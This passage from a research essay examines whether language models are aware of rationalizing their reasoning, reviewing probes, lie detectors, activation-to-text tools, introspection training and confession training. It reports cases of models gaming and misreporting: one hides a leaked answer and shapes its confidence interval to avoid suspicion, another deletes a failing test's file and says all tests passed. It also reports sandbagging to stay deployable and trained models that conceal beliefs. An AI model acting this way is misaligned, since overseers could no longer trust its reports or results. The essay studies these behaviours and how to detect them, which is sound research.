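It is also unclear what the probes detect. A response is labeled "motivated" by comparing two runs, and the model has no access to the other run while it responds. A model that is unsure of the answer is probably easier to sway, so a probe could predict motivated responses fairly well by detecting uncertainty, without detecting any representation of the model's own motives. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the behavior.

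Another of their probes recovered which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen, on exam questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model apparently represents the hint again as it nears its answer, even though its text never mentions the hint. But accuracy was also high at the end of responses that had not followed the hint. The result therefore shows that the model still represents which option was hinted, but not that it represents that the hint determined its answer.

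These results are all the weakest kind of evidence, and researchers have misread such evidence before. Earlier studies found that probes often told true statements from false ones better than the models' own outputs did, and some researchers concluded that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorted these disagreements into three classes: deception, where the output was confidently wrong while the probe was confidently right; confabulation, where the output was merely unsure; and heterogeneity, where the probe and the output did better on different questions. In many cases the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because the models confidently denied something they represented as true. By this standard, a motivated response would suggest deception only if the model also firmly denied that the hint had changed its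 answer, and Mirtaheri and Belkin did not ask their models whether it had.

### When a model calls its own step illogical

A model can also judge its own reasoning in a separate conversation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They looked for solutions that reached the correct answer through a clearly illogical step and never acknowledged it.

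One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ there are positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which didn't work. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more. The conclusion is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the model this step in a new conversation and asked whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, the model answered yes.

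DeepSeek-R1 also judged such shortcuts in its own solutions to be clearly illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues think this suggests that the models were aware of the errors. When models solved the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so the shortcuts were not random.

The models may have known that the steps were bad when they wrote them. They may instead have been able to judge the steps but not done so while writing, an explanation that fits the evidence at least as well and assumes less. The model was asked to look for an invalid deduction only in the second conversation. People who proofread their own work often find gaps they hadn't noticed while writing. The high rate of repeated shortcuts fits both explanations, because a problem whose answer is easy to guess but hard to prove tends to lead to a shortcut on each attempt.

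For Claude, the agreement also results partly from the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the steps of all six models in the study, and a step counted as a shortcut only if Claude found it illogical. DeepSeek-R1's judgments of its own steps are better evidence in this respect.

To decide between the two explanations, a researcher could train a probe to recognize invalid steps in other texts, then check whether it responds while the model writes its own shortcut. But a positive result would show only that the model represented a flaw in the mathematics. The phrase about careful examination is a claim about what the model did, so the model would be lying only if it also represented that it had examined nothing.

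In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues found rationalizations that a model could hardly notice from within a single conversation. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no 198 out of 200 times. When they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no 126 out of 200 times, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

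Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Either argument can look reasonable by itself, and the bias appears only when someone compares the two. A model answering one question doesn't have its answer to the other, so it would have to represent its leaning toward "no" to know that it was rationalizing. Probes could partly read this leaning before the reasoning began, but that again shows only that the model contained the information.

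### What a confidence rating reveals

A confidence rating is a model's report about itself, and there is good evidence that it draws on an internal state. In the experiments behind *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question and rated their confidence before they knew what would come next. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The study compares how well the rating predicts this choice with how well it predicts whether the answer is correct:

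$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For four models answering without extended reasoning, ratings on a labeled scale had a median gap of 0.13, compared with only 0.018 for confidence calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the options. The part of each rating that didn't overlap with those probabilities still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted whether it was correct.

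Steering one of the models, Gemma 4, along a direction related to its stated confidence also changed how often it stood by its answers. A model can therefore report something about how ready it is to stand by an answer, and related information in its activations affects its behavior. This is closer to awareness than anything the motivated-reasoning probes found. However, a model that has just argued for a hinted answer may be entirely ready to defend it. Its high confidence would then accurately report that readiness but give the user no sign of the hint.

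### Verifying a belief before calling a statement a lie

Researchers who test lie detectors need statements that a model makes while believing the opposite, and these are hard to get. A model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the words as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies.

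Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, count a false statement as a lie if the model believes, in the same context, that it is false. They don't require an intention to deceive, so their definition is broader than the traditional one.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some treat the user as female but deny having any information about the user's gender. Others invent citations or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. To verify the models' beliefs, they first discarded every response in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. In one response they kept, the model notes in its reasoning that the user is female and that its reply should deny knowing this.

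The obvious weakness of this check is that the researchers had trained the models to write such reasoning. So they also gave some of the models new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. For instance, a model translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French has to choose a masculine or feminine form. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the gender from their training in 78% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. The models that underperform at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

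The researchers then tested detectors on these models and on ordinary models that a prompt had told or pressured to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.50:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

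Part of the drop may come from where the researchers set the threshold for calling something a lie. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. A judge model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

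They also point out that their method is circular, since verifying a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. A model that knew its stated steps hadn't produced its answer, but never wrote this down, would fail the check and be left out of the test. None of their models lied about when an answer formed. To apply the method to rationalization, a researcher would need a model that writes in its reasoning that it already has its answer, denies this to the user, and also acts on that information in tasks that never mention it.

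### Internal signs of concealment

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains the clearest example of a model hiding where its answer came from. An earlier version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak and deliberately widened the confidence interval around it, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

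Anthropic found no concerning features active while the model wrote the search, so the leak was probably an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation also became strongly active while the model chose the interval. Anthropic found only a few cover-ups, all by earlier versions of the model.

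In this case, the plan is already visible in the written reasoning, and the features mostly confirm it. An active feature alone would be weaker evidence, because its label does not establish how it affects behavior. In another experiment from the same system card, strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model *less* likely to search for login credentials, and it often called the task unsafe and refused. Such a feature can be active during bad behavior and can also help the model recognize the behavior as bad and stop.

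Other cases depend more on internal evidence. Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active as it deleted the file. A tool that describes activations in words also produced descriptions that mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about being graded. Anthropic did not test whether these hidden thoughts about grading affected its actions.

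### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how this tool works. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

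$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The trained tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Their descriptions often contain invented details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, so the researchers advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens.

In one of their examples, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. A graph of the model's features, made with a separate method, supported this account.

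The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering a discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive. If so, it detected that two numbers did not match and left this out of its reply. That would show some awareness of a problem, but not that the model represented its answer as having come first.

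Such descriptions are easy to mistake for testimony, particularly as Anthropic's public announcement of the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the right state, not that its claims about the state are true. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone might be enough to rebuild the activation. A false claim about the model's purpose could then score as well as the true one, as long as the reconstructor still produced about the same activation.

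Šekrst and Geld add that the checks on false details covered claims about the text the model was reading, not about its thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming descriptions by other means, but researchers often have none in the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals.

This criticism seems right, and it applies to the descriptions of the leaked answer, one of which reads "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could have inferred this from traces of the text in the activation, as a human reader might from the transcript.

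The criticism is weaker where researchers changed an activation and observed the effect. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice but doubt that this influence makes the state a belief.

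The experiment shows that a model can act on information it leaves out of its reply, which is stronger evidence than a probe provides. But that information was about the task, so to test awareness of rationalizing in the same way, a researcher would need to find and edit a state that records when the answer formed.

### Verdicts on four cases

The evidence supports different conclusions for different kinds of rationalization. In the table, "confabulation" again means an unknowingly false account, not Liu's sense of an output the model is unsure of.

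| Case | Best evidence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers an easy question early, then writes steps | Probes can read the answer, and steering can change it | Not a lie; a claim that the steps produced the answer would be a confabulation | Fairly high |
| The model works backward from an answer the user suggested | Tracing the computation shows the model deriving the step from the answer | A false account, more likely confabulation or bullshit than a lie | Moderate |
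| Researchers steer the model to an answer, and it argues for it | The added direction changes both the answer and the argument | Confabulation, if the model presents the argument as the cause | High |
| The model writes that it should hide where its answer came from | The written plan, with matching features | Knowing concealment, and probably a lie | High for concealment, moderate for a lie |

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly give the same answer with and without reasoning when they hold a strong belief about the question, and that unfaithful reasoning is more likely when the belief is weak. An early answer is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is misleading, and worse evidence that it is deliberately misleading. Confidence in this conclusion is limited because few researchers have looked for an internal state that records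 whether the answer came before the reasoning.

In the second case, Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine problem, the model clearly used the suggestion in the user's prompt, so it had the information it needed for a truthful account. The tracing found no state that represented this as working backward, but it was not designed to look for one. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, models disclosed planted reasons much less often when the reasons sounded extreme, which makes it harder to rule out that some models selectively withhold facts about what influenced their answers.

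Steered models are the clearest case of models not knowing what caused their answer, because the cause is a direction that researchers added to the model's activations, and it appears nowhere in the text. Cox and colleagues used small models and did not warn them about the steering. But even the better models in the injected-thought experiments, which were told what to look for, missed most injections.

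The leaked-answer case is different because the model wrote that it wanted to avoid suspicion. The case also passes a rough version of Shkolnikov's test, since widening the interval made the submission a worse statement of what the model knew, and the only apparent benefit was avoiding suspicion. Whether this was a lie depends on whether the interval counts as a statement of the model's real uncertainty, and on whether one accepts that models have beliefs and intentions at all. The evidence is a single transcript, and Anthropic did not report rerunning the task with no one who might become suspicious. The model could also identify its source without introspection, by rereading the search results that contained the leaked number. When a model forms an answer internally after the Mbappé question, the text contains no such record.

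## Training models to report their own decisions

Most of the models in these experiments report poorly on themselves. This may be a fixed limit, or they may lack training. Ferrara found that Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", whether or not its activations had been changed, and then trained an adapter for it, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. Half of the 800 training examples included a change, which replaced the activations of the first three tokens at layer 16 with a random direction. The trained model detected all 100 changes in new directions and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a change. Ferrara reports a d′ of 5.15, which is finite only because of the standard adjustment for perfect scores.

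Qwen could therefore learn to make such reports with little training. But Ferrara tested the adapter only on the kind of change it was trained to report, at the same layer and tokens.

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), whose method Ferrara followed, trained seven models to report injected concepts and tested how far the training generalized. The best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

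They then computed concept directions in other ways and injected them into one of the trained models, Gemma 2 9B, at the same strength. Gemma detected the new directions 64% to 96% of the time when their cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% of the time when it was below 0.3. The model had learned to recognize a family of directions, not changes to its activations in general. It also ignored 94% of random directions, as it was trained to, whereas Ferrara's model had learned to report them.

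Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered Gemma toward wrong answers to factual questions, it gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time after the training, up from 14.1% before. This may be partly because untrained models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while trained ones stayed fluent. A model can thus learn to say that something has changed its activations without using this information to protect its answer.

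### Accurate reports without training on reports

Injected directions are artificial, so we can infer little from these results about a model's own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences and asked the models about them. They trained GPT-4o on choices made by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

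Afterwards, the weights the model reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. For the original GPT-4o, which had not trained on the choices, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result. When the researchers also trained the model to report the weights of half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, where they could look for the cause. A character scores an option $x$ by adding up its five attributes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight $p_i$:

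$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 50 when buying a washing machine. One machine is a fifth of the way up the noise range and two fifths of the way up the capacity range, so it scores −20 + 20 = 0. A second machine is three fifths of the way up the noise range and four fifths of the way up the capacity range, so it scores −60 + 40 = −20. If the machines are otherwise equal, the character picks the first one.

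The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on such choices alone. They inferred the weights it was using from its choices, asked it to state those weights in separate conversations, and correlated the two sets. Early in training, its choices already fitted the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported hardly matched those inferred from its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model had become good at describing its preferences without being trained to do so.

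This did not happen in the smaller Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. They chose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain why. With Gemma 4 31B, only some training runs produced accurate reports. In those runs, the reports improved at the same time as the choices rather than later.

### Where the preferences are stored

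Atkinson and colleagues compared the two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B by removing the trained adapter layer by layer and checking when the choices and reports stopped fitting the intended weights. The learned preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint.

They then tested whether this location matters by training different sets of layers in Qwen3-14B. Training all 40 layers did not teach the model to report accurately, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports markedly more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or ran opposite to them. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce words to use it. Similarly, later tokens can read a stored state only in layers above the one where it formed.

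If a report draws on the preference that drives the choices, the two tasks should also use some of the same machinery. The researchers took 32 new characters and trained two small adapters for each, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on top of the later one. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only those built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the small adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. This gave two long lists of numbers, which they compared by cosine:

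| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between choosing and reporting | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Layer that matters most for choosing | 38 | 49 |
| Layer that matters most for reporting | 38 | 38 |

A further test supports this. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and checked how well the model did on the other. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

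However, every accurate reporter was built on the checkpoint with more training, so the longer training might have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to reporting. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint. Characters with more overlap tended to get more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.197, and its margin of error almost includes zero.

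The overlap scores also vary too much to classify an individual model. Some models that reported accurately had little overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not depend on what they describe.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model to find out how it worked, then trained a copy of it to predict the results. In the task closest to rationalization, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and checked whether removing it changed the model's answer. The trained copy had to say whether the answer would change and, if so, to what.

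Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that its answer would change. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time. In another task, the models predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations, and Qwen again did better than Llama (64.0% against 54.1%).

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way other models cannot. A third task suggests a somewhat different explanation. The models received a direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations and had to describe what kind of text activates it. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which closely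 related models also have.

The hint task also does not require the model to remember anything. It concerns the answer the model would give without a chain of thought, so a model could work out its answers with and without the hint and compare them. This would be useful to an overseer, but the model would be recomputing its answers rather than reading a stored state.

The advantage in the hint task may not be robust either. Other researchers later trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Each model predicted the other about as well as it predicted itself, and the researchers could not explain why their result differed from Li and colleagues' result.

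### Confessing after the answer

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on answers it had just given. After the model answers the user, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

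In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right, which often fooled the judge. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training, even though the same judge scored them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting the failure is the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession, because a judge can easily check an error once the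 model has pointed it out.

The method fails on errors that the model is unaware of. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realized it had made a mistake. The training does not supply the missing knowledge. The judge has no record of what really happened, so it rewards a well-supported account of what the model believes it did. In a small reproduction with an 8-billion-parameter model, the honesty of confessions likewise depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work.

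Confession training may do little for a model that rationalizes without knowing it, because answering early usually breaks no instruction and the model may have nothing to confess. Even if the confession had to state whether the answer came before the reasoning, the judge could not check that claim the way it can check a word count. "I decided first" and "I worked it out step by step" might fit the same transcript equally well, in which case training would reward whichever account the judge finds more convincing.

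Confessions also seem better at reporting what a model did than why it did it. In one test, models learned that they would not be deployed if they scored too well. After confession training, some admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say they had done so to keep their scores low enough to be deployed. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced a model, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

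Barak and colleagues hope that a confessing model can use its attention heads to read all the internal reasoning behind its answer, including what it never wrote down. The model can't read all of it, because only some layers can read a given stored state, but it does have access to more than the text. We don't know whether it uses that access. Barak and colleagues propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's, but they had not yet done this.

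### Learned descriptions

The main objection to trained reports is that a model may only be repeating facts or guesses it has learned about itself. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. A researcher tests for introspection by changing a state in the model and checking whether the report changes with it, but the intervention might change the state and the report separately. For example, training a model to take risks might also teach it to call itself a risk-taker. The description would be true, but the model's tendency to take risks would not have caused it.

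Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their own results. In an online post, also titled *Self-Interpretability*, they write that the models may read off their choice process as it happens, or that the training on choices may have stored something the models later report.

Testing a model on held-out examples only partly answers the objection. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B hundreds of different habits and trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own. They then attached the adapter to copies with habits it had never encountered, including 56 from AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide their habits. The adapter got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56.

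The adapter cannot have memorized those habits, but the training that created a habit may have left a description of it in the model, which the adapter merely brings out. The adapter also makes models report habits they don't have, often ones from its own training data. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out an ability the models already have, because in a smaller model, adding a single fixed direction at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection.

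Atkinson and colleagues' overlap measure gets closer to an answer because it tests whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the model. But a stored preference that feeds into both would produce this overlap even if the model didn't observe its own decisions. This hardly matters when the report is about the stored preference itself, but it is a serious problem for reports about whether the answer came before the reasoning. That order can differ between two responses to the same question, so a learned description can capture at most what the model usually does.

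Morris and Plunkett argue that a good test needs an intervention that could plausibly produce a correct report only through the state itself. They originally thought Lindsey's injected thoughts met this standard. A reader then objected that a model might claim to detect a thought only to get a chance to mention the concept, the same worry that led Lindsey to change the prompt. Another commenter suggested telling the model to expect one concept and injecting a different one, so that a model looking for a chance to mention the injected concept would tend to say no. Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran a similar check on their trained Gemma, which named the concept they had actually injected 89% of the time, though its training had included such mismatches.

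For a model trained to say whether its answer came first, different controls would rule out different explanations:

| What the model might be doing | Control | Result that would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating what it usually does | Ask about many responses to one question, some settled early and some late | The reports differ between responses |
| Judging from the question and the text | Train a second model on the same labels, with only the text | The first model is clearly more accurate |
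| Working out the answer again | Change the stored state and leave the text alone | The reports follow the stored state |
| Noticing that something disturbed it | Push equally hard toward different answers | It names the answer it first leaned toward |

Li and colleagues' comparison most resembles the second control. Passing that control would not show that a model reads a stored state, because even without reading one, a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can.

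### Training on the order of events

No published study appears to have trained a model to report whether its answer came before its reasoning. One obstacle is getting correct labels. Cox and colleagues' probes could provide some, since they often predict the final answer before the chain of thought begins. But they are most reliable on tasks such as spotting anachronisms and weaker on logic puzzles. A model trained on their output might learn to go by the type of task, answering "I decided first" for anachronisms and "I worked it out" for puzzles.

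The labels would also go out of date. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on training models to name the factors that influenced their answers, points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model's decisions. Researchers therefore cannot prepare correct explanations once and reuse them for other models or throughout training. The same applies to timing, because training a model to report when it decided may change when it decides.

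Steering could provide better labels. Using the design described above, a researcher could steer a model only at the colon, keep the written reasoning the same, and train the model to report which answer, if any, it had first leaned toward. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results suggest that the model might learn only to recognize the directions used in training. The decisive test would therefore be whether it could tell early decisions from late ones on equally difficult questions without steering.

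Such an experiment could also help show whether the model fails to report because of a fixed limit or because it lacks a skill. If training worked only when the researcher steered the lower layers, the model would have the skill, but its ordinary early answers might form in layers too high for the model to use them in a later report.
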